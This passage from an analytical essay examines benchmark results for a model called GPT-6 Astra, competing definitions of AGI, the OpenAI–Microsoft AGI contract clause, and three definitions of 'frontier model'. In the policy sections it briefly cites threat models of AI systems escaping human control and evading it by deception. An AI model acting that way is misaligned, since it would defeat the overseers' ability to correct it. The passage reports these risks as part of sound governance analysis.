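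People can solve every game, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. In its July post about the benchmark, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in making the human standard look low, but it says it based the estimate on the official records of play.

Astra scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The table compares the two at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

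| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before each move. The Standard harness discards this reasoning after the move, so the model has only its own notes and no record of why it wrote them. As OpenAI described it in July, the harness also drops the oldest part of the record once a session passes 175,000 characters.

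The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long sessions into summaries, a step called compaction. In runs that solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens than the other harness and was about 3.7 times as fast.

TNW notes that Astra with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points (top row of the table). With reasoning off, there should be little private working to preserve, so the gain at that setting probably comes mostly from how the harness keeps the game's history.

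The Standard harness puts every model under identical conditions, and it also sets a test that ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass. That seems reasonable, because an intelligent player who knows she will forget her reasoning should learn to write good notes. Astra wrote very good notes, in a compact notation that it invented for each game.

OpenAI argues for the Provider Adapter on the grounds that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT lets them do so. Removing that reasoning tests the model in a condition its users never encounter. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment before, so the Provider Adapter seems the better test of whether Astra can learn a game as efficiently as a person. The Standard harness is better for ranking Astra against its rivals.

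The harness explains only part of Astra's result. In July, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two advantages, retained reasoning and compaction, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's scores come from a different set of games, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 38% and nearly 100% is too large to come from the harness alone. On its launch page, OpenAI nevertheless made the same mismatched comparison with Sol as the headlines did, and mentioned Astra's harness in a footnote.

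Live Science also reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford saw this and other shifting figures as signs of "benchmaxxing", the practice of repeating a test with small changes until the best score appears. This change may be innocent, since both numbers are in ARC Prize's results, at different levels of effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any level. Choosing the best of six runs still makes a model look better, though here only by about a point. The same explanation wouldn't cover OpenAI's brief revision of Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0%.

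In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that Astra surpassed them. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 per game that ARC Prize paid its testers.

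ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It warned when it launched the benchmark, before it had seen the score, that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true of work or ordinary life. Failure on ARC-AGI-3 is more informative than success, because a system that can't learn simple new games clearly lacks something that people have, while a system that can learn them may still lack other abilities.

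### Facts and choices of definition

Aguilera Briones tried to show how much of the disagreement depends on definitions. He tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition and a sixth position, that the term is too empty for a yes-or-no answer. The table lists his verdicts and how Astra might change them.

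| What the definition counts | Verdict of Aguilera Briones | After Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI | No change |
| Levels of performance and generality | Not AGI | Depends on evidence across a wide range of tasks |
| Scores on a battery of psychological tests | Not AGI | Unknown without a new score, especially for memory |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not AGI | Much closer, and perhaps met for simple games |
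| Replacement of human work | Undecided | Still undecided |
| Nothing, because the term is too empty | No verdict | No change |

Only the performance definitions supported the claim, and he rated that family poorly on whether it could settle a public dispute. In his view, these definitions leave the choice of tasks to whoever makes the claim and don't specify whether a system must act on its own. The claim requires success only on "many" tasks. It sounds more demanding because it mentions a well-educated adult, a phrase that Hendrycks and colleagues use for a much harder test in ten domains.

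The exercise has serious limits, most of which Aguilera Briones states. Working alone, he chose, grouped and scored the definitions and applied them to the claim, so it is unclear whether someone else would reach the same verdicts. He also wrote the claim, which is cruder than the argument of Chen and colleagues, who offer reasons for excusing some gaps as well as a count of tasks.

His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. For learning efficiency, he relied partly on a competition whose best 2025 entry solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2. The two figures aren't directly comparable because competition entries run on limited computing power, but the old verdict can no longer be based on models being bad at such puzzles.

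Disagreements about whether Astra is AGI divide fairly cleanly into questions of fact and questions of definition. The factual questions include whether Astra can run a six-month project, keep what it learns, stay reliable when a task changes slightly, and do most jobs better than the people who do them now. More testing would help answer these. But people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether AGI must have a body or goals of its own, or whether slow learning counts against a system that ends up equally skilled.

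Some replies to the Astra launch treat the lack of a stable definition of AGI as a reason to say that AGI hasn't arrived. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra hasn't achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If no definition is stable enough, a confident "no" is as unjustified as a confident "yes".

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Researchers could test this by giving Astra and eight-year-olds the same simple tasks. Walsh thinks AGI must match all human cognitive abilities, so such failures would mean that Astra isn't AGI by his definition. Chen and colleagues could accept that result and still say that AGI had arrived, because they never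 required a system to do everything that people can do.

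## The case for dropping AGI as a goal and as a contract term

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived matter more when a contract depends on the answer, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did until April 2026. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, and a declaration that OpenAI had built AGI would have changed what Microsoft got in return.

### The AGI clause

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Its contract with Microsoft from that year later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically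 valuable work", which is nearly the wording of OpenAI's charter.

OpenAI, as quoted by VentureBeat, said that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. The charter defines AGI so loosely that the board had a great deal of freedom in deciding this. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

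An unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly added a financial test. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Willison wonders whether AGI had simply come to mean $100 billion in profit. The Decoder describes the profits as an addition to the charter's definition. That reading fits "only when" better, because those words make the profits necessary but not sufficient.

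Until the money comes in, a system's ability to generate the required profit is a forecast, even if the figure looks exact. Profit is also a poor proxy for intelligence, since a brilliant system may earn little if competitors offer something similar for less. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI couldn't cut them off by declaring AGI before their full returns were in reach.

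The companies revised the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. AGI would then have had these effects:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service, Azure, would no longer be the only one through which other companies' software could use OpenAI's models.
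- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so it had much less to lose from a declaration of AGI than before. It could still lose its revenue share, which was reportedly about 20%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Transformer also noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they didn't explain either (OpenAI, 2026).

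Another part of the October agreement relied on compute thresholds, which are easier to check. They would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared. The companies didn't publish the thresholds, but engineers can estimate how much computing a training run used without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Two months after the joint statement, the companies amended the contract again. Under the terms published by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

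The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Field (2026) concluded in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the clause and the panel were gone, and Willison agreed about the clause. They are probably right, since the payments now have a fixed end and there is no exclusivity left to lose. The published terms don't cover Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the trigger tied to those rights could in principle have survived. However, Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

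OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so nobody knows how a court would have read it. Courts regularly apply loose terms such as "reasonable" care because they can compare many earlier cases, but they would have had none for AGI. Before October 2025, OpenAI would also have made the declaration itself, and it stood to gain from doing so. The companies tried to fix the clause with a profit figure and then with a panel, and in the end they used dates and a cap, which an accountant can check.

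The dates don't fully replace the original clause, though. The 2019 terms excluded AGI from Microsoft's commercial rights. Now, if OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that everyone agrees is AGI, Microsoft will have a licence to it. Someone who thinks no company should hold ordinary commercial rights over AGI has lost a safeguard, even if it was an unreliable one.

### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should drop AGI too, at least as a "north-star goal", a single aim that guides the whole field. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals and claim that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

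The trap that underlies most of the others is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. OpenAI's contract is a good example. Someone who read the charter in early 2024 would have thought AGI meant outperforming people at work, while documents for investors reportedly also included a $100 billion profit test, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss under a different trap. In research, one team might want a machine that learns new games quickly and another might want to automate accountancy. Both would say they are working towards AGI, and they might never notice that they disagree about what to build.

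Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider "AGI" more misleading than contested words like "fairness" and "privacy" because people often use it as if everyone had already agreed on its meaning. They don't object to contested words in general. Computer scientists have several incompatible mathematical definitions of fairness, and it is now widely understood that choosing between them involves values. Some scholars regard privacy as an essentially contested concept, in Gallie's sense, and think the disagreement helps the idea adapt to new technology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit *Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper with the grid of performance and generality, with examining the disagreements about AGI openly instead of assuming agreement.

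Their second trap is that vague goals "supercharge" bad science. They give the example of researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The everyday word made the result sound like a human faculty, but the experiment didn't establish that it was one. They also worry about researchers who explore many ideas, find one that works, and present it as if they had set out to test it. A goal as vague as AGI makes this easier because almost any improvement can count as a step towards it.

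The third trap is treating a choice about values as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, in which any choice of weights implies a view about which abilities matter, even though the mathematics looks neutral.

A goal can also win support through luck or money rather than merit, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the goal lottery. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while the AI industry bet on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Deep learning came back in the 2010s partly because hardware that suited it had become widely available. Their current example is the charter's focus on economically valuable work, which they object to because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. They are also wary of benchmarks such as ARC. Its creator wanted to encourage new approaches,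 but in practice people compete for the top score and the press reports the winner.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare the fifth trap, generality debt, to the technical debt programmers build up by taking shortcuts they will have to fix later. A developer can promise that a system will be useful for everything and put off deciding what it is for. If a hospital buys such a system, someone has to decide whether it will summarise notes, suggest diagnoses or talk to patients before anyone can test it properly, because each use calls for a different test. Their paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from coping with many tasks to handling many types of data, and a system can be general in one sense but not another.

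The last trap is excluding people from decisions about what to build. Image-recognition software from large technology companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after it came to light. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI makes this kind of exclusion worse because it is supposed to affect everyone and to match experts in every field. Few of the people affected have a say in its design, and most universities can't afford the computing power to pursue it in their own way.

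To avoid these traps, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting specific goals, pursuing a variety of goals and approaches, and involving more people in choosing them. Instead of funding "progress towards AGI", for instance, a public body could fund one project on software that helps nurses spot drug interactions and another on learning from few examples. Nurses would help decide what the first project should do, and people could tell whether either project had failed without arguing about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would also share computing power more evenly among lines of research.

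Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that some efforts, such as fighting climate change, may need a common goal. If AI research must have one, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI. A company that automates call centres and a union that opposes the automation could both sincerely endorse that goal, so it invites the same illusion of consensus. They reply that established methods can show whether technology meets people's needs, and they want democratic deliberation to settle what counts as a benefit. That is a reasonable answer, but people could also deliberate about what AGI should mean.

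### Watching for dangers instead

Governments can apply the advice about specific goals to safety by watching for particular dangers instead of waiting for AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) organises much of its national security plan around the dangers of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, states using it to gain a decisive military advantage, and AI systems escaping human control. Its proposed defences include tracking advanced chips, protecting the files that contain a trained model from theft, and making models refuse harmful requests.

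None of these measures requires deciding whether a system is AGI. The office worker that forgets everything between tasks would fail several definitions of AGI, but it would still be dangerous if it could guide an amateur through making a virus. A government that waited for AGI before acting would respond too late to that system, and it might act too early on one that met a broad definition but gave no more dangerous help than a textbook.

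The plan still uses some loose terms. Hendrycks, who also led the ten-domain definition of AGI, and his two co-authors define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which raises the familiar questions of which tasks and which humans. Their plan for deterrence relies on states threatening to sabotage a rival's "destabilizing" AI project, so each state has to judge when a project has become destabilising. Hendrycks and his co-authors list setting thresholds for escalation among their "wicked problems", which have ambiguous requirements and no purely technical solution. Naming dangers therefore works better for biological weapons, where testers can check whether a model helps with particular steps, than for the balance of power.

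### Is the word to blame?

Any ambitious goal that many people share might create these traps. One way to check is to imagine a government making "curing cancer" the single aim of medical research and to look for the same problems.

| Trap | How it could arise in cancer research |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Some people take a "cure" to mean five years without symptoms, and others take it to mean that the disease never returns |
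| Bad science | Researchers report that a drug shrinks tumours, and readers assume that patients live longer |
| Presumed neutrality | Officials treat the choice between prevention and treatment as purely medical |
| Goal lottery | Companies prefer drugs they can patent to cheap prevention |
| Generality debt | It hardly arises, because regulators usually approve a drug for stated uses |
| Exclusion | Trials recruit people who live near large hospitals, and patients have little say in what researchers study |

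Five of the six traps could arise without any mention of AGI. Some of the examples that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give also have little to do with the word. AI researchers neglected deep learning long before Goertzel chose the title of his book, and the mistakes of image-recognition software would have been just as bad if nobody had talked about AGI. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for language models in general and found that poor measurement is common there too.

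Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes the traps worse, which is compatible with all of this. But they support the claim mainly with examples and don't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. A fairer test would take papers on similar subjects from the same years and check whether those that mention AGI define their terms less clearly or make bolder claims than their results support. Even a difference wouldn't prove that the term was responsible, because researchers who tend to make bold claims may also be more likely to use it.

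Generality debt is the trap most closely tied to AGI, because the goal encourages developers to put off saying what a system is for. In cancer research, people may disagree about what a cure is, but everyone accepts that it is good when patients live longer and feel well. AGI researchers have no comparable outcome that would settle whether they are closer to their goal, so false agreement can last much longer.

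Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that however carefully researchers define AGI, "intelligence" and "generality" carry cultural associations that encourage people to project their hopes and fears onto it. The reaction to Astra in September supports their argument, because "the AGI era" made headlines in a way that a score on a set of puzzle games alone never would have.

Dropping the term AGI doesn't make a goal specific. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They planned to "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. A date and a job title sound more concrete than AGI, but a company that waits until the deadline to define its goal can hardly fail to meet it.

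### In defence of a loose term

Researchers often need a name for something before they understand it. In 1909, the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" for whatever in reproductive cells determines inherited traits, and he deliberately made no claim about what it was made of. If biologists had waited for an exact definition before using the word, they would have gone without it for decades, until the discovery that genes are made of DNA. In the meantime, the word helped them collect results about the same thing.

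The term AGI may have done something similar. When Goertzel adopted it for his book, most AI systems did one job, and people who wanted to build something broader needed a name for what they had in common. Requiring an exact definition first could have favoured whatever was easiest to measure, something Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain about.

Genes differ from AGI, though. Biologists who disagreed about what a gene was could still cross pea plants and count the offspring, and the counts limited what they could plausibly claim. Genes also existed in cells, where biologists could discover them. AGI is a target that people set for themselves, so further research may never reveal what it "really" is.

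Flight is a better comparison, because it was also an engineering goal. In 1890, the French engineer Clément Ader's steam-powered aircraft left the ground and travelled about 50 metres. People still argue about whether it flew, because they disagree about whether flight has to be sustained and controlled. Aircraft builders didn't need to settle this, because everyone could see that staying up longer and steering better were improvements. A loosely defined goal can guide research if people agree on what counts as progress, even if they disagree about when the goal has been reached.

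AGI meets this condition in part. Nearly everyone in the dispute would call it an advance if a system kept what it learned, made fewer mistakes and coped better with new problems, but they disagree about how much each of these matters. GPT-5's gains on the ten-domain test, for example, are impressive to someone who cares about breadth and much less so to someone who thinks intelligence depends on lasting memory. This disagreement may be useful for research if it leads different teams to work on different weaknesses. It does far more harm in a contract, because the parties need a yes or no answer on a particular day.

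A better definition might repair AGI both as a goal and as a contract term. Aguilera Briones regards AGI as a defective concept that people should redesign for the job they want it to do, in the tradition of Carnap's explication. He assesses definitions by whether someone can apply them as a test, how well they capture generality, whether they specify the comparison with people and how much a system has to do on its own, and whether the test stays fixed instead of changing to suit new systems. The ten-domain definition and Chollet's do best, but he gives neither full marks on autonomy or stability.

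He adds a separate audit of who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. The Microsoft clause would have done badly on this audit. In the 2019 version, OpenAI wrote the definition, its board would certify the result, and it stood to gain if the board declared AGI achieved. The 2025 panel improved the certification, but the public still couldn't see the definition the panel was supposed to apply.

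Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out repairing AGI as a goal, but they doubt that a sharper definition would be enough. Many people want AGI as a goal so that the whole field has one vision, they argue, and this would leave less room for other goals even if AGI were better defined. This is a good reason not to give AGI most of the money and computing power, but it isn't much of a reason for a team to stop trying to build a broadly capable machine, provided that the team says which abilities it means and how it will test them.

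It also does not rule out using a repaired definition in a contract. Suppose Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that AGI meant scoring at least 95% in each of the ten domains, as graded by a named outside laboratory. OpenAI would have had a reason to train its models for the test, and Microsoft to challenge the grading, which is partly a matter of judgement. They could still have ended up in court, but they would have been arguing about the scores on an agreed test, which the laboratory could have rerun.

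## Three meanings of frontier model

The term "frontier model" got its current meaning from a proposal for regulation, so its users had a practical reason from the start to say which models they meant. They have defined it in three main ways: models that are ahead of the others, models that could cause severe harm, and models that took an enormous amount of computing to train.

### From frontier research to frontier models

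People have used "frontier" as an adjective for advanced technology for decades. *Frontier AI* (Nerlich, 2023), a history of the phrase, cites a 1955 example about guided missiles. The earliest uses of "frontier AI" that Nerlich found in news archives were from around 2018, and several came from Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that China would train people to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, *CIO Magazine* wrote that the country was leading the way on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In both cases, "frontier" described research, not a class of models, and had nothing to do with danger.

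That changed on 6 July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied the term to powerful models that might be dangerous and proposed rules for the companies that build them. OpenAI posted the proposal on its website the same day under the title *Frontier AI regulation* (2023).

In October, Jack Stilgoe, a campaigner for responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term. Nerlich reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked Stilgoe for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July proposal. Four of its 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth had worked for the company as a contractor. OpenAI didn't coin the phrase, which had already been in print for five years. But its staff helped write the definition that turned the phrase into a policy term, so Stilgoe was right that the industry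 was involved.

Three weeks after the proposal, OpenAI and three other companies launched the Frontier Model Forum with a different definition. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, frontier models are large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition doesn't mention danger. The newspaper Dawn combined the two ideas in its report of the launch, saying that frontier models take AI to new levels and have capabilities that could be dangerous.

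Taken literally, the Forum's first definition excluded any model already released, because a released model is one of the existing models and can't exceed itself. Yet the Forum was open only to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models.

The British government initially chose the definition based on danger. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce". By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it defined the term in nearly the same words as a blog post by three people who had co-written the July proposal. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the official wording was based on rank instead. The safety commitments made there covered highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026). Adding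 "match" solved the Forum's problem, because the most advanced model now qualified.

### Models that are ahead of the others

The Frontier Model Forum has since changed its rule. A general-purpose model now counts as frontier if it outperforms all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", either on conventional benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum uses this rule for membership and made it broader than "state of the art" so that more organisations could contribute.

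An example with invented scores shows how the rule works.

| Model | Wide release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 60 |
| B | September 2025 | 70 |
| C | February 2026 | 65 |

In March 2026, A is the only model that has been out for a year. B and C both beat it, so both are frontier models. By October, B has also been out for a year, and C is no longer a frontier model because it doesn't beat B, even though C itself hasn't changed. B is still a frontier model because the rule compares it only with *other* models that are at least a year old. It will remain one until a better model has been out for a year.

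Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors with access to confidential information to check the safety claims of leading AI companies. For these audits, they count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best on a wide range of benchmarks. They consider the main difference from the Forum's rule to be that theirs includes systems. This could matter a lot, since the same model might be well behind the leaders in one harness and level with them in another.

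The two rules also differ in less obvious ways. The Forum's bar depends only on widely deployed models, while the state of the art might belong to a model that only a few customers can use. The Forum also lets a general-purpose model qualify through high-risk assessments alone, so one that was mediocre at most things but exceptionally good at cyberattacks could count under the Forum's rule, though probably not under the auditing rule.

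Brundage and colleagues admit that one drawback of a fixed time lag is that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems in scope. Suppose the best model today scores 80 and the lag is one year. If the best score a year ago was 60, every model that scores at least 60 is in scope. If progress has been slow and last year's best was 78, only models that score at least 78 are. Their conclusion seems right for the early part of a slowdown, but other companies would also have time to catch up, and many models might eventually score within that narrow range.

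It is a matter of choice how far behind the leader a frontier model can be. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a summary of policy workshops held in 2023, Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier, made up of models with unprecedented abilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that includes some models behind them. The Forum's definition was thin at first and is now thick. Others don't specify the thickness. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven models as frontier in May 2026, each from a different company, but didn't say how much worse than the best of them a model could be and still make the list. Any such limit also requires a way to rank models, and there is no agreed method.

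### Models that could cause severe harm

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They mean serious physical harm or global disruption of things society depends on, through misuse or accident. Their examples include a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, one with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deception. They acknowledge that it isn't clear where to draw the line.

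The word "could" matters in this definition because developers are supposed to assess a model's risks before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. A definition that covered only models known to be dangerous would apply too late. Anderljung and colleagues didn't think any model in use in 2023 had such capabilities, but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

To find these models, they suggested looking for foundation models that advance the state of the art, and to find those, they suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of compute. The 2023 proposal therefore contains all three meanings of "frontier model". Danger was the reason for concern, being ahead of other models was a sign of possible danger, and compute was a sign of being ahead. The three meanings stop referring to the same models when one of these signs fails, for example when the best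 model turns out to be harmless.

Some of the 24 authors would have preferred to define frontier development as the attempt to create new and broad capabilities. The paper acknowledges that the definition it uses is hard to apply, because a regulator has to estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules cover it, and one purpose of the rules is to make developers find that out. An appendix considers letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and update it as new evidence appears, but the list might keep growing until it overburdened developers. The paper concludes that none of its options for a legal definition seems fully satisfying.

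Danger also depends on the world, not only on the model. If software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, the model becomes less dangerous without changing. Anderljung and colleagues accept that models could leave the category in this way. But being overtaken wouldn't remove them, and Toner and Fist object that this is not what people normally mean by a frontier.

### Models that took enormous computing to train

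The third approach is to count any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute as a frontier model. Toner and Fist explain its appeal. For a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with ability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. In 2023, the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold would also have exempted small companies. Developers can plan a training run's size in advance, so they can know before training whether a rule will apply.

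A threshold can be a fixed number, as it is in several statutes, or it can move. Anderljung and colleagues mention the option of counting only models trained with more compute than any system already deployed. This frontier, measured by size, would include few models at a time, and few would stay on it for long.

Measurements of compute are also open to manipulation. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people respond by splitting large payments into smaller ones. Developers might similarly find creative ways to count a model's compute if crossing a threshold brought strict duties.

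Developers have also changed how they use compute. According to Brundage and colleagues, early rules focused on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. Two other uses have since become relatively more important. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The other is the computing a model does when it answers a question, which isn't part of training. Two models with identical training compute could therefore perform very differently.

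Defenders of compute as a measure mostly treat it as a proxy for capability or risk. Sexton calls it "workable", but he wants officials to be able to change the threshold and to designate models for their capabilities.

In a report dated November 2026, Ravindran and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras state that "there is no single agreed definition" of frontier AI. They list definitions based on relative capability, on capability combined with risk, on training compute, and on mixtures of these. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also dated November 2026 and co-led by Ó hÉigeartaigh, has its own definition. It covers models at the frontier of capability in "general-purpose or specialized domains", along with the agents and robots that people build on them, and it sets no compute threshold. Because it includes specialised models, it differs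 from the definitions used by the Forum and the auditing proposal, and from the 2023 definition based on danger.

### Four hard cases

The table classifies four cases using one definition of each kind: the Forum's current rule, the definition of Anderljung and colleagues, and a fixed compute threshold.

| Model | Ahead of the others | Could cause severe harm | Above a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
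| The best model of a year in which none is dangerous | Yes | Yes, until tests rule out danger | Only if it is large enough |
| A dangerous model that does only biology | No | No, unless it is an adapted foundation model | Probably not |
| An unreleased model that its maker uses internally | Yes, if it is good enough | Yes, if it could be dangerous | Yes, if it is large enough |
| A small model that copies a leading one | Yes, if it is good enough | Yes, if it could have the dangerous abilities | Not by its own training compute |

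The first case is realistic, since Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models in use in 2023 lacked dangerous capabilities. Some model is always the best, so a definition based on rank always counts at least one model as frontier, even if it is harmless. Whether this is a fault depends on the rules that apply to frontier models. If the developer only has to test the model and report the results, including a harmless one costs a little money and provides some reassurance. If the developer needs a licence, the requirement could delay a useful product for no benefit.

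Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery program that researchers used to search for poisons. It generated more than 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new ones that it predicted would be at least as deadly. A biology model that did the same for viruses would be extremely dangerous, but it wouldn't be a frontier model even under the definition based on danger, because that definition covers only foundation models.

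They leave out the virus model because anyone who trains a model to make pathogens more virulent can foresee the harm, so laws aimed at that activity can deal with it. A foundation model, however, may acquire a dangerous ability that its developer neither wanted nor noticed. Their definition is therefore about danger that could come as a surprise. Brundage and colleagues also exclude narrow models but suggest that auditors could use separate thresholds for particular risks. The World Internet Conference would include the virus model if it was among the best in its field. That makes sense in a report about risks in general, though rules written for chatbots might fit such a model badly.

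The unreleased model is a frontier model under the Forum's rule as soon as it beats the older public ones, because only the models it is compared with have to be widely deployed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine unreleased models too, since a company's own staff may use them and thieves may steal them. But their rule doesn't make clear whether a secret model counts as the state of the art. If it does, a rival's public model could be more than a year behind the state of the art without anyone outside the company knowing.

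It is also hard for outsiders to apply either of the first two definitions to a model they can't test, and this is where a compute threshold works best. Outsiders can't easily check the model's compute either, but the company could report it as a single number without giving anyone access to the model, and the firm that supplied the computing power might be able to confirm it.

A compute threshold works worst for distilled models. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Ravindran and colleagues explain that this can give the student some of the teacher's reasoning skills at a much lower running cost, although the advance itself still depends on the expensive teacher. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the teacher and 10²⁴ for the student. The student is well below the threshold, even if it is nearly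 as good as the teacher and just as likely to explain how to make a nerve agent. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then every student of that teacher would be a frontier model, including a tiny one that could do little more than sort emails.

The small copy might also be a frontier model in a sense that none of the three definitions covers. Ravindran and colleagues recommend treating the state of the art as a Pareto frontier, a concept economists use for trade-offs. A model is on this frontier if no other model performs at least as well with less compute, or better with the same amount. If one model scores 90 with 100 units of compute, another scores 80 with 5, and a third scores 75 with 20, the first two are on the frontier. The third isn't, because the second scores higher with less compute. This frontier is useful for choosing a model for a clinic with a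 small budget, but it doesn't identify the models that most need watching, since an efficient model may be neither very capable nor dangerous.

None of the definitions gives a sensible answer in all four cases, partly because they suit different purposes. A rule based on rank is good for deciding which new models to examine first, but bad for deciding when a model is no longer a concern. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models have overtaken it, and if its developer has published it for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it. Toner and Fist favour a relative definition and pair it with modest duties that fit it well. They would begin by requiring developers to register their most advanced models and give the government information about them, such as their training compute and test results.

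### Objections to the word itself

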